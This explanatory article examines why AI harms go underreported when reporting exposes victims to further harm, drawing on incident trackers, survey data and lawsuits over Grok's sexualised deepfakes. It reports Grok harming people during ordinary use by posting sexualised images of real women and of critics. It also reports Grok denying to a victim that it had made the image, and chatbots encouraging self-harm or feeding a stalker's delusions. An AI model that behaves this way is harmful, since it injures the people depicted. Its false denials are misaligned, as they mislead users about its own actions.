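# Underreporting of AI Harms When Reporting Exposes Victims to Further Harm

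## How AI harms are counted and how cases go missing

Underreporting of AI harms is the gap between the harm that AI systems do, or help people do, and the harm that is recorded. Some harm of every kind goes unrecorded, often because nobody noticed it or thought it worth writing down. Some victims also keep quiet because a report can hurt them again. For example, a deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. Someone who finds a sexual deepfake of themselves may have to show it to strangers to report it, and a news story may lead more people to look for it. A worker who complains about the software that sets their shifts may lose the shifts. The *publicity risk* of a report is the further harm a victim may suffer because the report makes them, or the harmful material, known to more people. Other things equal,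 harms with a high publicity risk appear less often in public records than harms without one, so comparing the two by counting records makes the high-risk harms seem less common than they are.

### The trackers

Most public counts of AI harm come from AI incident trackers, which are public databases of AI incidents, compiled mostly from news reports. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system played a part in alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. Researchers mainly use three of these trackers.

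The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, relies on volunteers. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 from 123 named contributors and 934 submitted anonymously. Most contributors come across an article about an incident and submit it, and an editor then checks it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the source describes a specific event, whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, and whether anyone suffered harm or came close to it. Near misses count, such as when a bank employee stops a customer from paying a scammer who used a cloned voice. The database groups articles about the same event under one entry and records allegations without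 ruling on them. By mid-2026 it held 1,460 incidents.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, uses software instead of volunteers to run its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and everything else. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor. Some of these are duplicates, because the software gathers articles on an event for only four days and may count later coverage as a separate event.

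AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI. The OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* page now describes it as an open resource independent of government and industry. Like the AI Incident Database, it invites public submissions, filters them and publishes those that pass.

Counts of AI harms vary a good deal between trackers. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. A single entry can also represent many victims. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for 2025 cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries and estimated that these represented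 between 10,014 and 110,025 instances, because some entries described individual cases and others drew on statements about whole groups of users.

The trackers can record a case only after somebody has published an article, a court filing or a social media post about it. Companies disclose little themselves. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged all three trackers into 9,001 incidents and matched 1,901 of them to companies that file reports with the US securities regulator. The companies had reported 33 of the 1,901 in those filings. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

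### Six filters between a harm and a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters that a case must pass to enter a tracker. The table lists each filter with an ordinary reason, unrelated to publicity, that a case might fail it.

| Filter | What has to happen | An ordinary way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and someone can notice it | A fake image goes round a group chat that its subject never sees |
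| Attribution | Someone recognises the harm as an AI failure | A claimant takes an automated benefit refusal for a clerk's decision |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | Nobody taped the phone call with the cloned voice |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | The victim doubts that anyone will act |
| Capture | The tracker picks up the report | The only article is in a language that no contributor reads |
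| Scope | The report fits the tracker's definition | The article describes a trend and no particular event |

The risk of further harm from publicity most directly affects disclosure and reporting. A victim may know what happened, know that AI played a part and have the screenshots, but tell no one. The risk can also affect other stages, and Mengesha and colleagues list the incentive not to disclose among the biases that operate across the stages. A person who wants an image gone has good reason to delete their own copy, which removes the evidence, so the case fails at recording. When a victim goes privately to the police or a helpline, the case fails at capture, because trackers work from public documents. Scope can also be affected, because editors of the AI Incident Database need to know what happened, to whom and in what setting. They do not need a name, but a victim who blurs the details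 so that neighbours will not recognise them leaves editors with less of this information.

A useful test for telling this cause of silence from the others is to ask whether the person would have reported if nobody beyond the recipient could ever learn of it. The claimant who never knew that software refused the benefit would still have said nothing. Mengesha and colleagues give an example of a case with almost no chance of inclusion, in which a credit-scoring model outside the English-speaking world gives lower scores to residents of certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, and nobody ever identifies the pattern. Those residents would not have reported either. Promises of secrecy do not help these people, because they first need to learn that an AI system made the decision.

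Most victims of image-based sexual abuse do not report it to the police, according to *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026). The term covers making, sharing or threatening to share intimate images of someone without consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Fear of publicity probably explains only some of the missing reports. The same paper describes an earlier exercise in which volunteers tried to report a simulated case. They ran into obstacles and suffered something like fear of the blank page when they had to describe the abuse, although they had no secret to protect. Some real victims presumably give up at that point. The share of victims who do not go to the police is therefore an upper limit on the share who stay silent because they fear publicity.

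The publicity a report brings depends partly on who learns the reporter's name. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, sort reporting systems on this basis. With a public report, which they call open, others can see the reporter's identity. With a confidential report, the recipient knows the reporter's name but keeps it from others. With an anonymous report, the recipient does not know who made it. Anonymity protects the reporter even if the recipient is careless or hostile, but it usually makes it harder to ask a follow-up question or to notice that two reports describe the same case.

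These labels apply to the person who reports, who may not be the victim. In the 934 anonymous submissions to the AI Incident Database, anonymity protects whoever sent in the article but not the person it is about, whose story was already public. The labels also don't specify how the harmful material is handled. A victim who reports an image confidentially may still have to let a stranger look at it.

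### Recorded cases and real cases

The arithmetic behind all this is short:

recorded cases = real cases × reporting rate

The reporting rate is the share of real cases that reach a given record, so it means little unless the record is named. The same harm may have a far lower rate for the AI Incident Database than for police files. The formula for the rate also assumes that nobody enters a case twice or enters one that never happened. Because of the OECD monitor's four-day limit, this assumption does not always hold.

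Reporting rates can be high. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Several groups of staff can report to those systems, and pilots have little to fear from reporting a collision. Nobody has a comparable figure for the share of AI harms that reach the trackers. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that all news reporting worldwide covers "a fraction of the lived realities of everybody experiencing AI harms", and that contributors submit only some of that coverage.

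Because a case must pass all six filters to reach a tracker, the share of real cases that the tracker records is the product of the six pass rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 68% of the cases arriving at each filter get through. The tracker then holds about 10% of real cases (0.68 to the sixth power). Suppose a second harm has the same pass rate at five of the filters, but only 3.4% of its cases get through disclosure and reporting because victims fear the publicity. The tracker then holds about 0.5% of those cases, a twentieth of the share for the first harm, because of the difference at that one filter.

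Suppose the 10% harm is wrongful denial of benefits, the 0.5% harm is intimate-image abuse, and the abuse is really ten times as common.

| | Real cases | Reporting rate (tracker) | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful benefit denials | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Intimate-image cases | 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 |

Intimate-image abuse is 10 times as common here as benefit denials, but benefit denials are 20 times as likely to be reported, so anyone reading the tracker would conclude that benefit denials are twice as common. The order flips like this whenever the ratio between the reporting rates is larger than the ratio between the real numbers.

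Underreporting would do much less damage if it affected both harms equally. If both had a reporting rate of 1%, the tracker would hold 10 benefit denials and 100 image cases. The totals would be far too small, which matters for setting budgets, but the ranking and proportions would be right. A single survey that established the 1% rate would let an analyst correct both counts by multiplying them by 100. When the rates differ, no single multiplier corrects both counts. In the example, the tracker holds 150 of 11,000 cases, an average rate of about 1.4%. An analyst who applied that average to both counts would estimate roughly 7,300 benefit denials and 3,700 image cases, which gives the right total but still ranks the two harms in the wrong order.

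Other fields faced this problem long before AI. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022), a study of the problems that residents report to city governments, uses the term "differential underreporting" for cases where people face similar problems but report them at different rates. A count alone cannot reveal this, because 50 records could mean 50 cases reported at a rate of 100% or 10,000 cases reported at 0.5%. Researchers studying New York's complaint line used the condition of buildings as a proxy for the true number of problems, so their results depended on how accurate that proxy was. Crimes can also go unrecorded after people report them. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) gives the example of Kensington, where racially mixed communities were less willing to report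 crimes, while white working-class residents did report them but the police tended to reject the reports. Crimes are undercounted in both groups, but for different reasons, so a remedy for one would not help the other.

Something like the invented ranking may already have happened with deepfakes. In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza (2026) classified 438 papers on deepfake detection. Of the 389 that addressed a particular threat, 276 dealt with fake video of public figures, and one dealt with intimate images that people make of classmates, colleagues or acquaintances. Raza ranks these peer-made images as the largest deepfake harm by number of victims, citing among other evidence a 2024 wave in South Korea that reached more than 500 schools. Fakes of classmates get very little news coverage compared with fakes of heads of state, which are covered internationally. Raza's ranking is plausible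 but uncertain, because it draws on hotline figures, fraud complaints, surveys and news, and Raza concedes that none of these is free of reporting bias. Thin coverage also only partly explains why researchers focused on other threats, since they cannot share collections of intimate images as they do celebrity face-swaps.

AI incident trackers record many deepfakes. Booth reports that since 2023 the AI Incident Database has logged more incidents linked to deepfake video than to autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. But the deepfake category includes both scam advertisements that use a famous face and fake pictures of a schoolgirl, and a large total can hide a very low reporting rate for one kind of case.

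### Who relies on the counts

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, drawing mainly on the AI Incident Database. It warns that coverage leans towards English-language media and highly visible cases. The rise may come from more harm, wider use of AI or more active reporting by journalists, and the count alone is not enough to separate these causes.

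Uneven reporting can distort comparisons between kinds of harm more than it distorts a yearly total. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, among them synthetic media, child safety and privacy, and tracks each theme's share of coverage. This is sound as a study of media attention, but a ministry that read the shares as shares of harm would be making the mistake in the table above. There is still demand for such a reading. Mengesha and colleagues consulted 42 people who work on AI risk in government, industry, research and civil society, and found that they consistently wanted to know which harms are growing.

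Insurers also want counts of AI harms, because they have to price the risk before any harm occurs. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares an index of incidents, built partly on the AI Incident Database, with the growth in AI use. It suggests that public attention will probably raise the count, while growing familiarity with AI will lower it as single incidents stop being news. It also suggests that underreporting probably far outweighs the effect of public attention. If so, an insurer who relied on the raw count would charge too little, and the error would be largest for products whose victims have the most to lose by reporting.

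## What reporting can cost a victim

A victim who reports a sexual deepfake may have to show it to police officers, lawyers and platform moderators, according to *When justice fails*, an explainer from UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality. The agency also says that the victim's name may enter official records, the case may draw press attention, the abuser may sue for defamation, and officials may not believe the victim. Strangers may also search for the images, and people who resent the complaint may make new ones.

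UN Women gives almost no figures for the harms victims face when they report. Most of the evidence comes from lawsuits and from victims who talked to journalists, so it leaves out those who never spoke up because of these harms.

Many of the cases involve Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. In late December 2025 users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs posted on X. Grok posted the results as public replies. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimates that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

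### Showing the images and being believed

UN Women reports that police, lawyers and moderators ask victims to view and describe the abusive material repeatedly. They also ask whether the victim is sure the image is not real, or whether she has shared intimate images before. The agency does not estimate how many victims this deters from reporting.

Victims of deepfakes may have to persuade an official both that the image is fake and that a fake can do harm. AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* draws on testimony from 25 victims. One was a journalist in Brazil whom more than 20 X accounts had targeted with fake nudes. She waited at first, and when the attacks continued she contacted the police, who acted as if she were overreacting because the photos were fake. Police in Britain told a sex worker that they could do little about an AI-generated picture, since nobody could know whether it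 was really her. People around both women also told them they should have expected this after posting pictures of themselves. Testimony from 25 victims cannot show how common such responses are, but two very different women in two countries reported the same one.

The first person to complain may also get nowhere with the platform. A South Carolina woman posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X on January 2, 2026, and woke the next day to find that Grok had put her in a revealing bikini. Rios's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) gives her lawyer's account. She reported the image to X several times a day, and X removed it on the third day, after more than a hundred people had seen it. She also complained to Grok, whose replies included an apology but denied that it had made the image or could make images at all. She lost about five hours of unpaid work. She spent part of that time telling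 people that the picture was fake, so that they would not think she had taken it herself, which meant drawing more attention to it.

Reporting images may also leave the victim less able to track them. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of the website MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X in November 2026 over Grok images that sexualised her and removed her hijab. Her allegations are unproven. According to Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), she says X first responded to her report by hiding the images only from her. If so, she could no longer see them spread or save copies as evidence. She went to the police a day or so after finding the images, and about nine days later they advised her to make her X account private. For someone who runs a publication, that means giving up much of her audience.

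### A name on the record

AlgorithmWatch reports that most platforms ask for identifying information before they take an image down. Most people can give it at little risk, but a sex worker who keeps her legal name separate from her work may lose that separation. One refugee in Turkey, who had done sex work while settling there, received fake nudes from an acquaintance who threatened to go to the authorities. The Turkish government and the international refugee authorities might have helped, but both could also have imposed sanctions on the refugee.

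Victims can lose a great deal if they are identified. Another sex worker, from Poland, had to move house after fake nudes spread online, because the photographs used to make them showed parts of the home and neighbourhood, and then spent months in unstable housing. An ex-partner caused that exposure, not a report, but a leaked report could do the same. UN Women warns that in some communities a sexual deepfake can trigger so-called honour crimes, including killings.

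Going to court usually makes a victim's name public, because US courts presume that parties will use their real names. In *Doe v. Tea Dating Advice, Inc* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained that a plaintiff can stay anonymous only if her need for anonymity outweighs both the prejudice to the other side and the public's interest in knowing who is suing. The plaintiff in that case persuaded the judge that publishing her name could lead to harassment.

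Courts refuse some other plaintiffs' requests for anonymity. In February 2026, a federal court in South Carolina refused a pseudonym to a sales representative who was suing her employer for sex discrimination and retaliation. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) gives the reasons: she was an adult, she had not sufficiently shown a risk of further retaliation, her opponent was a private party, and her anonymity could be unfair to it. The court reached this decision even though it accepted that her allegations of sexual harassment were sensitive. In *Doe v. Lombardo* (2025), a woman who says traffickers exploited her appealed a similar refusal. Her lawyers argued that the lower court had ignored the physical danger of litigating against those traffickers. Neither case involves AI, but a deepfake victim who sues also can't be sure that a court will allow a pseudonym.

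A name is also hard to withdraw once it is public. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, a judge barred the law professor Eugene Volokh from naming, in any future writing, a plaintiff in a dispute over intimate images. Volokh appealed, and a different judge lifted the ban as unconstitutional. Volokh's earlier writings already included the name, and his readers remained free to repeat it.

For victims of image-based sexual abuse, a published name also gives strangers something to search for. The bikini image of the South Carolina woman had reached little more than a hundred people when X removed it. A news story about a named plaintiff can reach thousands, and some readers may look for surviving copies. This is plausible, and at least one court has accepted it, but it remains a prediction. Showing how often it happens would require counting searches before and after victims' names appeared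 in the press.

### Retaliation

The clearest evidence of retaliation with new images comes from people who criticised Grok in public. On New Year's Day, Jess Davies, a British campaigner who had spent five years researching explicit deepfakes, wrote on X that the abuse resulted from choices by the people who built the tools. *Grok deepfakes* (Davies, 2026) describes the response. She received hundreds of hostile comments. One user attached her profile picture and asked Grok to put her in a bikini made of cling film, and within two minutes the chatbot had posted what amounted to a nude. Another user posted three more images made with a different app, so blocking Grok alone would not have protected her. When Davies began filming a documentary on the subject in 2021, the BBC's safety team had warned that talking about it could make her a target.

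A woman who went through the same thing wrote in The Independent that dozens of others who spoke out met the same response. This is one woman's impression, and it covers only people who spoke publicly. Quietly filing a takedown form attracts much less attention. But victims do not always know how private their report will be, and anyone following the Grok affair in January 2026 could see what happened to the women who complained publicly.

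The platform can also retaliate. Ashley St. Clair, a writer and political commentator who has a child with Musk, reported deepfakes of herself to X and asked for their removal. By her account in NewsNation's *Mother of Elon Musk's child sues his AI company*, X first replied that the images broke no rules, then promised not to allow images of her without her consent. According to KEYT, a California television station, she alleges that Grok kept making such images even after she publicly told it that she did not consent. She says X then removed her premium subscription and verification mark and stopped her from earning money through her account. xAI replied "Legacy Media Lies" when the Associated Press asked about her lawsuit.

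xAI also sued her. TheWrap's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Ex Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok-Generated Sexual Images* reports that the company claimed more than $75,000 in a Texas federal court for breach of contract, on the ground that its terms of service oblige users to bring disputes there. St. Clair told Fortune (2026) that the terms did not apply, because her case was about images that others had made of her and had nothing to do with her own use of the platform. In July 2026 a judge in New York refused to delay the transfer to Texas of what appears to be her case, according to Mealey's' *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). A company may have an honest interest in enforcing its contract, and a court may well agree with it. For the next victim with an X account, it is still a reason to expect that a complaint could cost money.

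Evidence on defamation suits is weaker. UN Women warns that abusers may bring them but cites no example. Such suits do follow other accusations of sexual misconduct. The law firm Proskauer discusses *Roe v. Smith*, in which two former students sued a classmate for defamation after a school investigation found no basis for the allegations against them. They too wanted to use pseudonyms, but a California appeal court refused. Someone harmed by a fake image may find it easier to prove the abuse than an accuser who has only her word. Naming the person who made the image is riskier, though, especially when it came from a throwaway account.

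### *Doe v. X.AI*

The South Carolina woman sued as Jane Doe on January 23, 2026, on behalf of everyone in the United States whom Grok had shown in sexualised or revealing deepfakes without consent. Three more plaintiffs later joined her, and KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* gives their accounts. An Ohio plaintiff posted a photograph on January 1 and says Grok published at least six altered versions over the next two days. A man from New Jersey posted a shirtless picture on January 4 and found two altered ones the next day. Both reported the images to X. (Some legal reports describe all four plaintiffs as women.) The fourth plaintiff, who is not alleged to have used X, says a relative used Grok to make sexual images of her from pictures taken when she was a minor. Nobody shared those images on X.

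In May 2026 xAI asked the court to make the plaintiffs use their real names. The company argued that they had not shown they needed pseudonyms to protect their privacy (Curley, 2026, *Musk's XAI Opposes Anonymity In Deepfake Suit*). It made a separate motion against the fourth plaintiff alone, though the images of her had never been on X. In June xAI's lawyers filed another brief seeking one plaintiff's real name, arguing that using it would follow the federal rules, serve the public interest and raise no privacy concern (Mealey's, 2026, *Entities Behind Grok AI Contest Need For Pseudonymity In Deepfake Suit*).

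The company also had practical objections. *Nudified deepfake victims in suit against xAI can remain anonymous*, a post on the legal blog internetcases, reports the company's argument that pseudonyms would complicate witness interviews and raise its costs. The complaint has some basis, since a lawyer who wants to ask a plaintiff's colleagues about damage to her career has to tell them whom the questions concern, and secrecy makes that awkward.

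On July 30, 2026, the court ruled for the plaintiffs on every point and let all four keep their pseudonyms. One of its two main grounds was the risk of retaliation. The judge considered the threatened harm severe because further deepfakes could cause distress and damage reputations and jobs. The judge also found the plaintiffs' fears reasonable, because people who publicly criticised Grok's deepfakes had commonly faced harassment campaigns. The plaintiffs were unusually vulnerable, in the judge's view, because anyone who learned their names could use xAI's own product to make more images of them. *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* (Kim, 2026) also reports that the judge found the fears of harm and retaliation reasonable.

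The other ground was the nature of the images. If the names came out, third parties could find and view the images, which would make the original harm much worse. In response to xAI's objections, the court held that the company had not shown that pseudonyms would materially raise its costs.

The protection covers only public filings, so xAI can learn who the plaintiffs are during discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. In the terms used for reporting systems, the plaintiffs have confidentiality but not anonymity. The court also left open whether to require full names at trial to deal with any bias among jurors. A plaintiff who could not bear being named would have to settle or drop out before trial.

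KQED reports that the judge also rejected xAI's motion to overturn an earlier order allowing pseudonyms, and that two days before a hearing the plaintiffs asked for the courtroom to be closed whenever the argument might reveal who they were. xAI was also trying to pause the case and move it to Texas, arguing that the three X users had each clicked "Got it" on notices of new terms and kept using their accounts. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that the judge refused to pause or move the case.

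Volokh (2026) argues that letting a plaintiff use a pseudonym while the defendant is named is unfair to the defendant in at least some kinds of case, especially those involving claims of sexual assault. An accusation can ruin a private person, and the public can check a named accuser more easily. The argument applies less strongly to xAI, a large company already facing worldwide criticism over the same product. It would apply more strongly to a teenager whom a classmate accuses of making a fake nude. The classmate would also find it harder to win a pseudonym on the reasoning in *Doe v. X.AI*, because there would probably be no public record of harassment campaigns to cite.

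Some lawsuits have no victims as plaintiffs. Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, over Grok images in November 2026, according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026). A state sues in its own name, so victims do not have to put their names on the case, although some may still have to give evidence.

### Harms other than sexual images

Reporting other AI harms can also expose victims to further harm. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, a woman alleges that ChatGPT fed her ex-boyfriend's delusions while he stalked her for months. She says he used it to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her, sent them to her family, friends and colleagues, and later left voicemails threatening her safety. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why the Pseudonymity in Doe v. OpenAI?* (2026) asks why she should be able to sue under a pseudonym when most people who sue over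 injuries cannot. One possible reason is that if she used her real name, any future employer could find the case and its descriptions of the false reports. A pseudonym would not protect her from her ex-boyfriend, because he already knows who she is.

A person who depends on the organisation at fault has the same difficulty. When a worker complains about scheduling software, her employer can often identify her from the shifts she describes. Hiding her name from newspapers would hardly help, because her employer is the one who can punish her. The South Carolina sales representative would have been in this position even if she had been allowed to use a pseudonym, because she was suing her employer. Someone who lives on a benefit and challenges the agency's algorithm is in a similar position.

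Lawsuits over chatbots can also expose private conversations, which are often the evidence. If a family sues over what a chatbot told a relative, the company's lawyers will probably ask for the full exchange, and perhaps for medical records and messages to friends. A judge can keep these out of public files, but the family would still have to give them to the company. The exchange may include things the relative wrote that nobody in the family had read.

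### When a victim will report

A simple rule brings these costs together. A victim reports if

chance of useful action × benefit > effort + chance of being identified × loss from being identified

All amounts are in the same invented units. The benefit might be the removal of an image. The effort is what reporting takes even if the report stays secret, such as the hours the South Carolina woman lost. A victim counts as identified when people who can hurt her learn who she is.

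Suppose a report has a 0.3 chance of leading to useful action, with a benefit of 10 if it does. The effort of reporting is 1, and the chance of being identified is 0.2. If L is the loss from being identified, the victim reports if the expected benefit of 3 is more than 1 + 0.2 × L, so only victims with L below 10 report. If a better channel cuts the chance of identification to 0.05, the limit rises to 40. The table shows how this limit changes when other values are changed one at a time.

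| Situation | Who reports |
|---|---|
| Starting case | Victims with L below 10 |
| Effort falls from 1 to 0.5 | Victims with L below 12.5 |
| Chance of useful action rises from 0.3 to 0.6 | Victims with L below 25 |
| Chance of being identified falls from 0.2 to 0.05 | Victims with L below 40 |
| Chance of useful action falls from 0.3 to 0.1 | Nobody |

In the last row, the expected benefit of reporting only equals the effort, so no victim would report even if secrecy were perfect. A confidential form therefore cannot correct the underreporting in a police force's figures if the force dismisses deepfakes because they are fake.

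If victims follow this rule, records will also make the harm look milder than it is. Suppose that, of 100 victims, 50 would lose 5 if identified, 30 would lose 20 and 20 would lose 60, for an average of 20.5. In the starting case only the first 50 report, so the average in the records is 5. With the safer channel 80 report, and the recorded average rises to about 10.6. The 20 people with the most to lose do not report in either case, and would do so only if the chance of identification fell below about 0.033.

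This is compatible with the common finding in crime surveys that victims report serious crimes to the police more often than minor ones, because a more serious crime usually raises both the benefit of reporting and the possible loss from it. A burglary victim who lost a great deal has more to gain from the police and an insurer than one who lost a bicycle, and neither has much to fear from being known as a victim. When the benefit of reporting grows with severity and the possible loss hardly does, the worst cases are the most likely to appear in the records.

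The result changes if the loss grows faster than the benefit. Suppose that for a harm of severity s, the benefit is 10 × s and the loss is 5 × s². With the starting chances and effort, a victim reports if 3 × s is more than 1 + s², which is true only when s is between about 0.4 and 2.6. Victims leave the mildest cases unreported because the likely benefit doesn't justify the effort, and the worst because the likely loss from being identified is too great. Cutting the chance of identification to 0.05 raises the upper limit from 2.6 to about 11.7 and barely changes the lower one.

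Sexual deepfakes may well follow this second pattern. A more explicit image hurts the victim more if strangers find it, but the benefit of reporting it may not increase as much, since people can save copies that no platform can remove. This is a guess, and testing it would require data on unreported cases by severity.

The loss also depends on who the victim is. A mild bikini image could be disastrous for a woman whose relatives might attack her over it, while a far more explicit one might only infuriate someone with supportive friends and a secure job. The safer conclusion is therefore that records miss the people with the most to lose from being identified, rather than the worst images. Victims also rely on their own estimates of the risk, which may be wrong, and some report on principle whatever the consequences.

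Public figures often have less to lose by reporting, because their names are already attached to the images. St. Clair and Al-Khatahtbeh both sued under their own names, while all four plaintiffs in *Doe v. X.AI* asked for pseudonyms. Three lawsuits are far too few to test this pattern, but they are consistent with it and suggest that a collection of named cases will overrepresent well-known people.

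## Using surveys to estimate how many cases go unreported

Victims who fear being identified rarely appear in police files or AI incident trackers, so counting them requires another source. In a victimisation survey, interviewers ask a random sample of the public what has happened to them and whether the police heard about it. A woman who would never take a fake nude of herself to the police may still tell an interviewer about it, because the interviewer does not need to see the image and will use her answer only as part of a total.

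### How the surveys work

The main survey of this kind in the United States is the National Crime Victimization Survey. It measures crimes such as rape, assault and theft rather than deepfakes, but it has decades of data on sexual violence, whose victims face some of the same risks when they report. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) describes the method. Statisticians sample metropolitan areas and counties, and then homes within them. In a typical year interviewers question about 240,000 people aged 12 or over in about 150,000 households. They first ask screening questions to find out whether anything happened in the previous six months, a limit that reduces how much people have to remember. They then fill in a detailed report on each crime, including whether the police found out, and why or why not.

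Because the same people answer both questions, the survey directly gives the share of crimes reported to the police. The reported and unreported crimes fit the same definition and fall in the same period. Often, though, no survey has asked about the record an analyst is studying, such as one hotline's files. The analyst then has to divide the hotline's count by a survey's estimate of all victims, and any mismatch between the two sources distorts the result.

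Such mismatches arise easily in crime statistics. *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney, 2026) explains that the FBI's figures on crimes recorded by police include killings as well as nonfatal crimes. Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, compared the FBI's figures with survey results. Between 2023 and 2024, the violent crime that survey respondents said the police knew about rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, while the FBI's figure fell by about 5%. Lohr thinks differing definitions may explain some of this. For instance, the survey counts more acts as sexual assault than the FBI does.

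Surveys can find people who knew about a harm and kept quiet, but they miss people who never knew, such as benefit claimants unaware that software refused them. A woman who doesn't know that a fake image of her exists will truthfully say she hasn't been targeted, and only an audit of online content could find her case.

### How many sexual assaults reach the police

According to Tapp and Coen, the police learned of 23.6% of the rapes and sexual assaults that respondents described in 2024, compared with 47.9% of all violent crimes and 75.0% of car thefts.

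The 23.6% figure should be read with caution because it was 46.0% in 2023. Tapp and Coen call the drop statistically significant, but it seems unlikely that victims' behaviour changed so much in a year. The sample was also much smaller than usual, with 109,341 respondents, because the government was testing a new questionnaire in 2024 and gave the old one to only half of the households. Respondents described about 2 cases of sexual violence per 1,000 people, so the percentage is probably based on a couple of hundred cases at most. The percentage for robbery, which is also rare, rose from 42.4% to 73.4%.

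The survey's estimates of 481,020 cases in 2023 and 560,890 in 2024 together imply that the police heard about roughly 34% of cases, a steadier figure than either year's alone. This is close to the long-run average for women and girls. ICPSR's *Three decades of NCVS data show a recent drop in reporting* summarises a study by Fleming and colleagues, who found that about 70% of incidents over 30 years never reached the police. They also found that reporting dropped by 12 percentage points in 2018–2021, so some of the recent fall may be real. As a single estimate, "about three in ten" is better than the 2024 figure.

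Even that number overstates how many victims choose to report. Tapp and Coen count a crime as reported if the police learned of it in any way, including from a witness, a relative or a school, or because officers were already there. A stranger who sees a street assault can call the police without asking the victim. This probably happens less often with a deepfake, since the people who have seen it may be the ones sharing it.

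Young people's cases are especially likely to go unreported. The police heard about 21.9% of violent crimes against 12- to 17-year-olds in 2024, compared with 57.6% of those against people aged 65 or over. The 2023 figures were almost the same, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance in the smaller sample.

### Why victims do not go to the police

Tapp and Coen name several reasons why victims do not report crimes, only some of which concern who would find out. The table applies the earlier test of whether a guarantee of secrecy would have led the victim to report.

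| Reason for not reporting | Would secrecy change the decision? |
|---|---|
| Fear of reprisal | Yes, if secrecy keeps the report from the person who might retaliate |
| Not wanting to get the offender in trouble | Not if the police would act on the report |
| Belief that the police would not or could not help | No |
| Belief that the crime was too trivial | No |
| Belief that the crime was a personal matter | For some people |

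The last reason is ambiguous. Victims who call a crime a personal matter may have settled it with the offender, or they may dread anyone knowing. Fear of reprisal is a little clearer, but it covers only part of the publicity risk. It includes a woman who expects her ex-partner to hit her if the police visit him, but it may leave out a woman who expects no revenge and cannot bear the thought of colleagues looking for the picture. Counting the victims who mention reprisal would therefore not show how many stay silent because of publicity.

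A survey on deepfakes could ask victims whether they would have gone to the police if they had been certain that nobody else would find out. People are not very good at predicting what they would have done, so the answers would be rough. But they would separate the victims whom a confidential channel might help from those who expect the police to do nothing.

Victims who expect little from the police often have good reason. In 2026 Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, and the campaign group End Violence Against Women published a report on online violence that drew on a nationally representative survey of 2,000 women in the UK. Tech Times UK's *'I Felt Violated and Unsafe'* (2026) summarises the findings. Most women who had experienced online violence told neither the police nor the platform. Of those who said they had gone to the police, 17% said that nobody investigated their case.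 This percentage is approximate because it comes from far fewer than 2,000 women. Others said that officials misunderstood the complaint, took too long or told them to change their own behaviour.

Tech Times UK also describes a woman whose intimate photographs hackers stole and posted. The police warned her that she might break the law by looking for where people had shared the pictures. They gave her a safety leaflet, told her not to expect much from technology companies, and closed the case. They reopened it after she hired a law firm. Secrecy would not have helped her much at that stage, since strangers had already used her personal details to contact her. Her images were real, but a deepfake victim could get the same response from the police.

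Some victims may also consider whether the police will believe them. MCASA's *Why Survivors Don't Report* (2025), a fact sheet on sexual assault, cites a study of the US survey data that found that people who forcefully resisted an attacker were more likely to report the assault. They may have expected officers to take them more seriously, but resistance may also go with injuries or attacks by strangers, which could make reporting more likely for other reasons. A deepfake victim has no chance to resist, and officers may doubt that anything serious happened, as the Brazilian journalist and the British sex worker found.

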